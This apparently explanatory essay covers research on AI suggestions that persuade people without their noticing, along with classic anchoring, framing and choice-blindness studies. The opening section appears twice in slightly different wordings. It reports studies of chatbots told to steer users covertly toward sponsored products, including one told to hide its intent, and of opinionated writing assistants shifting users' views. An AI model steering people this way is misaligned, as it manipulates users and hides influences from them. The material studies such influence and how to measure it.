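# Persuasion by AI suggestions that people do not notice

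## What it means to be persuaded without noticing, and how that is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems complete people's sentences, rank their options, summarise events for them and advise them on decisions. This help can change what a person thinks or chooses, and psychologists and computer scientists study how often that happens without the person noticing. For example, a woman is writing an email to a colleague about a congestion charge, a fee that her city plans for driving into the centre. She types "I think the charge will", and her email assistant suggests "hurt small shops in the centre" in grey text after the cursor. She presses tab to accept the words and sends the email. A week later she tells a neighbour that she is against the charge.

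Hundreds of millions of people use AI for help with writing, according to *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). It is hard to know whether the grey text changed this woman's mind. She may already have worried about the shops, or she may have had no view until the software supplied one, and she might not be able to tell which.

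### Terms

A suggestion is a cue, an option or a piece of wording that makes a person more likely to think or choose a particular thing, with or without an argument for it. (Older research used the word for an idea that a hypnotist gives a subject, who then seems to act on it involuntarily, and for the spread of ideas and moods through a crowd.) Persuasion is a change, caused by communication, in what someone believes, prefers or does. The grey text was a suggestion whether or not it changed what the woman believed, preferred or did, but it persuaded her only if it did.

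Two effects long studied in laboratory psychology recur often in work on AI. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number or answer seen earlier, even an irrelevant one. If the assistant fills in "£15 a day" before she has thought about a fair fee, her own figure will probably be closer to £15 than it would have been otherwise. Framing is a change in judgment caused by how the same facts are worded, selected or ordered. The charge may reduce the shops' trade and also speed up the buses, and a completion that mentions only the shops makes the charge seem harmful.

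Slant is a consistent lean in a system's output toward one side, whether or not anyone intended it. Some slant is hard to avoid. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of writing with an opinionated assistant, points out that even an assistant that avoids openly political content has to offer some framings, examples and arguments and leave out others. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) coined the term "latent persuasion" for when a language model produces some views more often than others and so shifts its users' views. They stress that a model may be opinionated by accident.

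### Five things a person can miss

The woman with the email could fail to notice any of the following.

1. The cue itself. She types fast, takes the grey words for her own next thought, and an hour later would deny that the software had offered her anything.
2. The source behind it. She knows that the software wrote the words, but not what led it to write these words: the text it learned from, an instruction from the vendor, or a paying client.
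3. The slant. Over a month the assistant completes forty of her sentences about the charge, and thirty-five of the completions go against it. She reads them one at a time and each looks sensible.
4. The aim. Somebody may have set the assistant up to turn people against the charge. If nobody did, there is a slant and no aim to discover.
5. The effect on herself. Her opinion has moved, and she believes that she always held it.

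People can notice that an assistant's suggestions are slanted without noticing that the suggestions influence them, or the reverse. Her colleague favours the charge, so the completions irritate him and he sees the slant within a day. He concludes that they cannot influence him, but he may be wrong. Another user knows that the assistant changed her mind, because she had never thought about the shops before, but she doesn't realise that nearly all its completions lean the same way.

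*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment on a financial decision in which researchers assigned a conversational AI a ranking of the options in advance. The AI argued for that ranking regardless of how the participant had ranked the options. Participants clearly detected that the AI was tailoring its case to their personal context, but their rankings still moved toward the AI's. They could notice the tailoring without knowing that the AI would have argued for the same ranking with anyone.

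AI assistance can also change how writers come across to readers, which the writers may not think to check. Röttger's team had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI, and readers who did not know which were which found the AI-assisted writers more opinionated. The writers objected to many of the changes in how they came across but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about those changes, so people do not necessarily reject an influence they have noticed.

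Covert influence is influence whose source, aim, slant or effect the influenced person does not recognise. Since these come apart, the bare statement that an influence was covert says rather little until it specifies which of them the person missed. (Philosophers and lawmakers have definitions of their own.)

### The questions that researchers ask

Noticing has few outward signs, so researchers mostly ask participants whether they noticed. They usually ask after the task, because a question about bias at the start would make people wary.

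The least leading way to find out whether people noticed is to ask an open question. Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two of the three groups wrote with an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-3 and that the researchers had set to argue for one side. When the researchers afterwards asked what the study was about, most people named opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants, and only about 14% mentioned that it might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. This low figure is hard to interpret, because some people may have noticed the slant but not thought it worth mentioning, and the question asked about the study's purpose and only indirectly about the slant.

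Answers to a closed question are easier to count. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", and in some conditions the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose those. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or steering. When the chatbot promoted the sponsored books but had no instruction to hide this, and the books were not labelled as sponsored, 22.3% said yes. However, people who are asked this question learn from it that there may have been something to notice.

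The wording of the question matters too. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", so someone who found them reasonable but one-sided had no good way to answer.

Salvi and colleagues then asked everyone who had said yes to name the products that the system had favoured. This tests detection, which means correctly reporting that a system favoured something, rather than only suspecting bias. In the condition just described, the suspicious participants were right about 80.1% of the products they named. The team scored everyone who had reported no bias as zero, which gives the overall accuracy of 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). The overall figure is low almost entirely because of the people who suspected nothing.

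In other measures, researchers ask people about their choice without mentioning the system. If a researcher asks the woman why she opposes the charge, she will say that it hurts small shops. Her answer is an attribution, which is what a person names as the source of a belief or choice. People who never saw the grey text would also give this reason, so her not mentioning the assistant doesn't prove that she overlooked its influence. Comparing groups can prove more. If twice as many people mention the shops after seeing that completion as without it, and none of them mentions the assistant, then the group as a whole has left out one of the causes of its opinion.

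A researcher may also ask people whose decision it was, on a scale from "entirely mine" to "entirely the assistant's". This measures how much they feel the decision was their own. Someone who pressed the tab key to accept a suggested completion was free not to, and can sincerely call the sentence their own even if they would have written something different without the suggestion.

The most direct approach is to ask people how much their opinions changed. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About 34% agreed when the assistant's suggestions supported their view, and about 20% agreed when the suggestions opposed it. The first group also accepted more of the suggestions, and "inspired" may be accurate for them even where no opinion changed. A more precise version would ask each person to estimate the change in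 points on the opinion scale, then compare the average estimate with the measured difference between the groups.

Memory can distort any such estimate. At the end, the same researchers asked participants what they had thought of social media before the discussion. The assistant had also shifted these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). If people's memory of their earlier opinion has moved in the same direction as their current opinion, they will find less change than there was when they compare the two.

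### False alarms

Some people will call almost any text biased if a researcher asks, so the share of readers who call a slanted text biased can overstate how many noticed the slant. In an invented example, 30 of 100 people who read a slanted text call it biased, as do 20 of another 100 who read a balanced text on the same subject. Awareness of the slant accounts for only the difference between the two groups, about 10 percentage points (pp).

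A slightly more careful sum assumes that everybody who sees the slant says so, and that people who see nothing say "biased" 20% of the time. If p is the share who really see it, then

p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.3

and p is 12.5%. Either way, most of the 30 would have said the same of a balanced text.

People sometimes report bias that isn't there. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), a user study of two writing tools, several participants reported biased suggestions although the researchers had found no evidence of bias in either tool. The paper partly attributes this to many participants coming from related fields and having heard a good deal about AI bias. The researchers may be wrong that the tools were balanced, though. One participant complained that nearly all of their suggestions had to do with academic work, which is a kind of slant.

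To subtract false alarms, a study needs a comparison group that uses a balanced system and answers the same question. Jakesch and colleagues had no such group. Their control participants wrote without an assistant, so only people who had used a slanted one answered the questions about balance and influence. Salvi and colleagues lacked one too, since every condition included sponsored books, but asking participants to name the products they thought were promoted partly makes up for this. One book in five was sponsored, so guesses would be right about 20% of the time. On the search page, where sponsored books simply appeared at the top of the results, people who reported bias were right about 24.4% of the products they named, hardly better than guessing. Overall accuracy there was 2.9%, which implies that roughly 12% of searchers reported bias (2.9 ÷ 24.4). Compared with that rough baseline,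 the 22.3% among people who used the persuading chatbot is much weaker evidence of awareness than it seems on its own.

There are also errors in the other direction, because a person who agrees with a slanted text may read it carefully and still find it fair. In the social media experiment, 10% of participants denied that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable when the assistant supported their view, compared with 30% when it did not. The assistant was strongly slanted for both groups, as raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen. Presumably many in the first group noticed the content of the suggestions but did not consider it slanted.

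### From group results to single persons

Nobody can observe what the woman would have written without the assistant, so researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a system. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the task, which means that a difference afterwards, beyond what chance alone would produce, comes from the system. This method measures influence across a group, whereas noticing is measured by asking each person. Most claims that people "were influenced without noticing" combine the two measurements, even though a difference between groups doesn't show which individuals were influenced.

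In the e-book experiment, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only placed those books first, and 61.2% did when it argued for them. If we assume that the arguments put nobody off, about 27 of every 61 people who chose a sponsored book from the persuading chatbot would have chosen one without the arguments. We cannot tell from the data which people these were. A participant who chose a sponsored book and noticed no steering may have been steered without noticing, or may have been one of the 27, in which case the arguments did not steer her choice.

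Comparing people who noticed the slant with people who did not is a poor way to tell whether unawareness made individuals easier to persuade, because noticing was not randomly assigned. Suppose that an assistant favourable to social media has no effect on anyone's views. Fifty of its users like social media and fifty dislike it. If 10% of the supporters and 30% of the critics notice the slant, the rates that Jakesch and colleagues found, then 5 supporters and 15 critics notice, while 45 supporters and 35 critics do not. Afterwards, 56% of the non-noticers support social media, compared with 25% of the noticers. This gap could look like evidence that unawareness left people open to persuasion, but it arises only because critics noticed the slant more often than supporters did.

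The bias can also run the opposite way, because strong persuasion is easier to spot. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, and detection accuracy fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. If the chatbot pushes harder in some conversations than in others within a single condition, the people it pushes harder may be both more influenced and more likely to notice. Comparing people who noticed with people who didn't would then make it look as if noticing made them easier to influence.

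Group figures can still give a minimum for how many people were persuaded without noticing. The persuading chatbot raised the choice of sponsored books by 34.4 pp, so, sampling error aside, it changed the choice of at least 34 people in 100. About 78 in 100 reported no bias. Since 34 and 78 add up to 112, at least 12 people in 100 must be in both groups. If the chatbot's arguments put nobody off the sponsored books, the number is at most 34. This is solid evidence of hidden influence, but the minimum is much smaller than readers might expect from 61% persuaded and 78% unaware, and group figures cannot identify which people were steered without reporting it.

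The same calculation for the social media experiment does not show that anyone was persuaded without noticing. After writing with the favourable assistant, 45% of people said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% in the control group, a difference of 10 percentage points. Since at least 10% of participants noticed the slant, everyone whose opinion changed could in principle have been among them. I think that would be an unlikely coincidence, but these percentages alone do not rule it out.

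## What it means to be persuaded without noticing, and how that is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems complete people's sentences, rank their options, summarise events for them and advise them on decisions. This help can change what a person thinks or chooses, and psychologists and computer scientists study how often that happens without the person noticing. For example, a woman is using an email assistant to write to a colleague about her city's planned congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre. She types "I think the charge will" and pauses. The assistant suggests "hurt small shops in the centre" in grey text after the cursor. She presses tab to accept the words and sends the email. A week later she tells a neighbour that she is against the charge.

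Hundreds of millions of people use AI for help with writing, according to *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). It is hard to say whether the grey text changed this woman's mind. She may have already worried about the shops, or she may have had no view until the software supplied one, and she might be unable to tell which.

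### Terms

A suggestion is a cue, an option or wording presented to a person that makes one thought or choice more likely, with or without an argument for it. (Older research used the word for an idea that a hypnotist gives a subject, who then seems to act on it involuntarily, and for the spread of ideas and moods through a crowd.) Persuasion is a change in what someone believes, prefers or does, caused by communication. The grey text was therefore a suggestion even if it didn't persuade the woman.

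Work on AI often discusses two effects that psychologists have long studied in the laboratory, anchoring and framing. Anchoring occurs when the first number or answer a person sees pulls their later estimate towards it, even if it is irrelevant. If the assistant fills in "£15 a day" before she has thought about a fair fee, her own figure will probably be closer to £15. Framing is a change in judgment caused by how the same facts are worded, selected or ordered. The charge may reduce the shops' trade and also speed up the buses, and a completion that mentions only the shops presents it as a loss.

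Slant is a consistent lean in a system's output toward one side, whether or not anyone intended it. Some slant is hard to avoid because, as *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of writing with an opinionated assistant, points out, any assistant has to offer some framings, examples and arguments and leave out others. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "latent persuasion" for when a language model produces some views more often than others and so shifts its users' views. The paper stresses that a model may be opinionated by accident.

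### Five things a person can miss

The woman with the email could fail to notice any of the following.

1. The cue itself. She types fast, takes the grey words for her own next thought, and an hour later would deny that the software had offered her anything.
2. The source behind it. She knows that the software wrote the words, but not what led it to write these words: the text it learned from, an instruction from the vendor, or a paying client.
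3. The slant. Over a month the assistant completes forty of her sentences about the charge, and thirty-five of the completions go against it. She reads them one at a time and each looks sensible.
4. The aim. Somebody may have set the assistant up to turn people against the charge. If nobody did, there is a slant and no aim to discover.
5. The effect on herself. Her opinion has moved, and she believes that she always held it.

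People can notice the slant in an assistant's suggestions and miss its influence on them, or the reverse. Her colleague favours the charge, so the completions irritate him and he sees the slant within a day. He concludes that they cannot influence him, but he may be wrong. Another user knows that the assistant changed her mind, because she had never thought about the shops before, but she does not realise that nearly all its completions lean the same way.

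*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment on a financial decision. A conversational AI argued for a ranking of the options that the researchers had assigned to it in advance, regardless of the participant's own ranking. Participants clearly detected that the AI was tailoring its case to their personal context, but their rankings still moved toward the AI's. Detecting the tailoring does not mean they knew that the AI had its ranking before the conversation began.

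AI assistance can also have effects that writers do not look for, such as changing how they come across to readers. Röttger and colleagues had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI, and readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted found the AI-assisted writers more opinionated. The writers objected to many of the changes in how they came across. They still preferred the AI-assisted text after disclosure (telling people about an influence through a label, a warning beforehand or an explanation afterwards), so people do not always reject an influence once they know of it.

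Covert influence is influence whose source, aim, slant or effect the influenced person does not recognise. Since these come apart, the bare statement that an influence was covert conveys rather little until it specifies which of them the person missed. (Philosophers and lawmakers have definitions of their own.)

### The questions that researchers ask

People rarely show outwardly that they have noticed an AI's influence, so researchers mostly ask them whether they did. They usually ask after the task, because a question about bias at the start would make people more alert to it.

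The least leading way to measure whether people noticed is to ask an open question, because it doesn't suggest an answer. Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two of the three groups wrote with an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set to argue for one side. When asked what the study was about, most people named opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants, and only about 14% mentioned that it might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. But a low figure is hard to interpret, because some people notice something and don't think it worth mentioning, and this question asked about the purpose of the study and only indirectly about the slant.

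Answers to a closed question are easier to count. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", and in some conditions the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose those. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or steering. When the chatbot was promoting sponsored books that were not labelled, and had not been told to hide the persuasion, 22.3% said yes. But people who are asked this question learn from it that there may have been something to notice.

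The wording of the question also matters. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", which left no good answer for someone who found them reasonable but one-sided.

Salvi and colleagues then asked everyone who had said yes to name the products that the system had favoured. This tests detection, which means correctly reporting that a system favoured something, not just suspecting bias. In the condition just described, 80.1% of the products that suspicious participants named were correct. The team scored everyone who had reported no bias as zero, which gives an overall accuracy of 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). The overall figure is low mostly because so many participants suspected nothing.

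Researchers can also ask people about their choice without mentioning the system. If a researcher asks the woman why she opposes the charge, she will say that it hurts small shops. Her answer is an attribution, which is what a person names as the source of a belief or choice when asked to explain it. People who never saw the grey text would give the same reason, so her failure to mention the assistant does not show whether it influenced her. Comparing groups can provide better evidence. If twice as many people mention the shops after seeing that completion as without it, and none of them mentions the assistant, then the group as a whole has left out one of the causes of its answers.

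A researcher may also ask whose decision it was, on a scale from "entirely mine" to "entirely the assistant's". The answer measures how much the person feels the decision was their own. The woman chose to press the tab key, so she can sincerely call the sentence hers even if she would have written something different without the completion.

The most direct approach is to ask people how much their opinions changed. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About 34% agreed when the assistant supported their view, and about 20% when it opposed it. The first group also accepted more of the suggestions, so they may have agreed because the assistant inspired them, even if it didn't change their opinions. A more precise version would ask each person to estimate their change in points on the opinion scale, then compare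 the average estimate with the measured difference between the groups.

Any such estimate relies on memory, which can also shift. The same researchers asked participants at the end what they had thought of social media before the discussion, and the assistant had also shifted those recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). If a person's remembered opinion has moved in the same direction as their present one, they will underestimate how much they changed when they compare the two.

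### False alarms

Some people will call almost any text biased if a researcher asks. In an invented example, 30 of 100 people who read a slanted text call it biased, as do 20 of another 100 who read a balanced text on the same subject. Awareness of the slant accounts for only about 10 percentage points (pp) of the 30%, because about 20% of readers say "biased" even when there is no slant to notice.

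A slightly more careful sum assumes that everybody who sees the slant reports it, and that people who see nothing say "biased" 20% of the time. If p is the share who really see it, then

p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.3

and p is 12.5%. Either way, most of the 30 would have said the same of a balanced text.

People do seem to report bias that isn't there. *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023) describes a user study of two writing tools in which several participants reported biased suggestions, although the researchers had found no evidence of bias in either tool. The paper partly attributes these reports to the fact that many participants came from related fields and had heard a lot about AI bias. But the researchers may have missed some bias. One participant found that the suggestions were mostly about academic work, which is a bias of a sort.

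To subtract false alarms, a study needs a group that uses a balanced system and answers the same question. Jakesch and colleagues had no such group. Their control participants wrote without an assistant, so the researchers asked only people who had used a slanted one about balance and influence. Salvi and colleagues also had no condition without sponsored books, but they partly filled the gap by asking people who reported bias to name the sponsored products, which helps separate guesses from well-founded suspicion in a way that a yes/no question cannot. One book in five was sponsored, so a person who guesses will be right about 20% of the time. On the search page, where sponsored books appeared at the top of the results, people who reported bias were correct on 24.4% of the products they named, hardly better than guessing. Overall accuracy there was 2.9%, which implies that roughly 12% of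 searchers reported bias (2.9 ÷ 24.4), most of them on little more than a hunch. With the persuading chatbot, people who reported bias were correct on 80.1% of the products they named, so most of the suspicion was well founded.

Errors also occur in the other direction, because a person who agrees with a slanted text may read it carefully and find it fair. In the social media experiment, 10% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant supported their view, compared with 30% when it did not. The slant was strong, since raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen. Presumably many participants who agreed with the assistant understood the arguments in the suggestions but did not consider them unbalanced.

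### From group results to single persons

Nobody can observe what a person would have written without the assistant, so researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a system and compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the task, so a difference afterwards that is larger than chance alone would produce comes from the system. This method measures influence across a group, whereas noticing is measured by asking each person questions. Most claims that a system influenced people without their noticing combine the two measurements, but a difference between groups doesn't show whether any particular person who noticed nothing was influenced.

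In the e-book experiment, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only placed those books first, and 61.2% did when it argued for them. So of every 61 people who took a sponsored book from the persuading chatbot, about 27 would have taken one without the arguments, provided that the arguments put nobody off. The data do not show which people these are. If a participant chose a sponsored book and noticed nothing, the chatbot may have steered her, or she may be one of the 27 who would have chosen one anyway.

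Comparing people who noticed a slant with people who did not does not reliably show whether individuals were persuaded without noticing, because the two groups were not formed at random. Suppose that an assistant favourable to social media has no effect on anyone's opinion. Fifty of its users like social media and fifty dislike it, and they notice the slant at the rates that Jakesch and colleagues found, 10% and 30% respectively. Then 5 supporters and 15 critics notice, while 45 supporters and 35 critics do not. Afterwards, 56% of those who did not notice support social media, compared with 25% of those who did. Unawareness seems to have left people open to persuasion, but the gap exists only because supporters were less likely to notice the slant.

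The bias can also run the opposite way, because strong persuasion is easier to spot. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, and detection accuracy fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. If the chatbot pushes some people harder than others within a single condition, those people may both change their choice more often and notice more. Comparing people who noticed with people who didn't would then make it look as if noticing made people easier to persuade.

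Group figures can still give a minimum for how many people were steered without reporting bias. The persuading chatbot raised the choice of sponsored books by 34.4 pp, so, sampling error aside, it changed the choice of at least 34 people in 100. About 78 in 100 reported no bias. Since 34 and 78 add up to 112, at least 12 people in 100 must have been steered and reported no bias. If the arguing put nobody off, the number is at most 34. This is a solid result about influence whose slant people did not report, but the numbers are a good deal smaller than "61% persuaded, 78% unaware" might suggest, and we can't tell from these figures which people were steered without reporting bias.

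The same calculation for the social media experiment does not show that anyone was persuaded without noticing. After writing with the favourable assistant, 45% of people said that social media was good for society, against 35% in the control group, a difference of 10 pp. At least 10% of participants noticed the slant, so everyone whose opinion changed could have been among them. That would be an odd coincidence, but the percentages alone do not rule it out.

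Some experiments do see change person by person, because they collect an answer before the AI gives its own. In *What's the Difference?* (2026) 81 participants chose a diagnosis, received an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. They changed it in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it confirmed their choice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports the same pattern for a simpler task, in which people judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They changed their answer on 32.7% of trials when an algorithm disagreed and on 0.3% when it agreed. With so few changes after agreement, it is fairly safe to put a change after disagreement down to the AI. (Agreement may itself hold people in place, so trials with no AI answer at all would make a cleaner baseline.)

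One drawback of this method is that participants know they are looking at an AI's answer. Neither the cue nor its source is hidden, so they can miss only a slant, an aim or the size of the effect. A person may sensibly change her answer if the machine is usually right. The change is automation bias only if she accepts the machine's recommendation instead of checking for herself, and the change alone does not show whether she did. People may also stick to a first answer once they have given it, which is why Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for an overall opinion before the writing task. The method may not work for the email assistant, because the grey text appears mid-sentence, possibly before the woman has a first answer to record.

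## Laboratory psychology of influence without awareness

Psychologists had been studying unnoticed influences for decades before anyone wrote with a language model, and experiments on AI suggestions borrow many of their methods. The older experiments use simple cues, such as a number, a verb or a word flashed on a screen. The experimenter knows exactly what each participant saw and can compare it with what the participant says afterwards.

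### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than this number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. (The article does not give the number of participants.)

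In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed an anchoring index to measure the strength of the pull. It is the difference between the two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel of fortune this gives

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36.

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The index cannot show whether the 10 lowered people's estimates or the 65 raised them, because testing that requires a third group who see no number.

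Anchoring has replicated well. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, lists demonstrations in price estimates, negotiation, legal judgment and estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated a set of well-known experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Their four anchoring questions produced larger effects than the original study. However, their anchors were true statements, for example that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, so participants had some reason to use them.

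*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) tested whether an uninformative number affects people's estimates when nobody asks them to compare it with the answer. Students drew a number from a bag, supposedly at random, but it was always 1,930. Some compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book and then estimated something unrelated, the number of countries in the United Nations. The number still raised their estimates, except among students who considered themselves knowledgeable about the question. In another experiment, students copied out numbers for what they believed was a handwriting study and then answered a separate health survey. Copying five pages of numbers raised their estimates of how many students would get cancer, but copying one page did not, evidently because people have to give a number some attention before it affects them.

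Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably, the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. If people stop adjusting too soon, they should end up nearer the anchor when they have less time, but later tests have given this prediction little support.

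The main rival explanation is selective recall. When people consider whether the anchor could be the answer, they look for facts that fit it, and those facts are still on their minds when they estimate. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested this in 2000 by asking Germans whether the average car cost more or less than a certain amount. People given a high amount were then quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes", while those given a low amount were quicker to recognise the names of cheaper cars. A more recent proposal is that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. In one experiment in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), participants were less likely to move at least 6 units from the anchor when the maximum was 6 than when it was 15.

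The explanations differ in what a person could notice. Suppose a woman is writing an email about the congestion charge and an assistant fills in "£15 a day". If she adjusts down from £15, she knows she used the figure and misjudges only how far to adjust. If the figure reminds her of expensive parking and other cities' high fees, she will give those facts as her reasons, and the facts are true. She may not realize that £5 would have brought different facts to mind.

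Wilson and colleagues also tested whether a warning protects people from the influence of an anchor. They asked 408 students who knew little about the subject to estimate the number of physicians in the phone book. Students who saw no anchor gave an average of 219. The others first compared the number of physicians with an ID number, and most of them received one of seven kinds of warning. Five of the warnings correctly explained that having a large number in mind raises people's estimates, and four of these added that the ID number might have this effect. Students who received such warnings before making the comparison still averaged between 487 and 539. When the researchers told people, wrongly, that large numbers lower estimates, the average was 641. So people did try to correct their answers, but they relied on the warning for the direction of the correction and had no information about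 how large it should be. In another experiment, with 58 students, a prize for accuracy did not help either.

Knowledge seems to protect people better. *What have I just done?* describes research on Germany's change from the mark to the euro. Before the change, anchors affected price estimates more in euros than in marks. Several months after it, when people had grown used to the euro, the pattern reversed.

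### Framing

The standard demonstration of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first programme, and only 22% chose it. The wording alone made a difference of 50 percentage points. Klein and colleagues replicated the effect in 2014, at about half the original size.

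Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. But people may also learn something from the wording. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell discuss the finding that people may prefer beef described as "75% lean" to beef described as "25% fat". They suggest that a listener may reasonably take the two descriptions to mean slightly different things, since a speaker who mentions the fat may be hinting that there is a lot of it. This inference is sound only if the speaker had a reason for choosing that wording.

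Each participant in the disease problem saw only one version, so they could not have noticed the difference between the versions. The experiment did not test whether they noticed anything else about the wording.

### False explanations and swapped choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own choices, and guess at them as an onlooker would. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Shoppers said they had chosen based on quality. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

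A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues made false explanations easier to identify. Its 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% including suspicions they voiced only later. Many who missed a swap explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected, and some pointed to details, such as earrings, that the face they had actually chosen did not have. The researchers called this choice blindness.

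People also miss swaps on more important matters, such as their moral and political views. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and a colleague gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral principles and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues altered some of their participants' answers on political issues, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, participants' attitudes were still closer to the altered answers than before, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for those answers.

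### Suggested memories

The wording of a question can change how people remember an event. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students whose question said the cars "smashed into" each other estimated about 41 miles per hour on average, while those whose question said "contacted" estimated about 32.

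The verb may only have helped people settle on a number. In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of an accident. The researchers asked a third of them the speed question with the verb "smashed", asked another third with "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of the group not asked about speed. Since some people report glass without any prompting, the verb accounts for about 20 percentage points of the 32%. Many later experiments have found that misleading details supplied after an event can enter people's accounts of it.

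### The bias blind spot

People generally think biases affect others more than themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. They also found that people who had rated themselves better than average still insisted their ratings were accurate after reading how a bias could have inflated them. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated two of these experiments with 969 people and again found that people rated themselves less biased than others.

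People hold the same belief about influences they have just experienced. In the large experiment on warnings, Wilson and colleagues had students rate the influence of the anchor on a scale where 5 meant no effect. The students gave themselves an average of 5.23 and other people 5.53. Warnings changed their ratings of other people but not of themselves. In the smaller experiment with a prize, however, students whose prize depended on a different question rated themselves as slightly more influenced than others, and the researchers could only guess why. In the choice blindness experiment with faces, 84% of the people who had missed every swap said that they would notice if somebody tried such a trick on them.

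### Subliminal cues

A subliminal cue is too brief or faint to perceive consciously. In 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, claimed to have increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola in a cinema by flashing messages on the screen. Other researchers could not reproduce the result, and five years later he admitted that his experiment was a gimmick, according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*.

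*Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006) revived the idea in a testable form. While participants worked on a visual task, the researchers flashed either the name of an iced tea, "Lipton Ice", or a meaningless string of letters 25 times. Participants then chose between the iced tea and a mineral water. According to a summary by Veltkamp, Custers and Aarts (2010), the flashed name made participants more likely to choose the iced tea, but only if they were thirsty.

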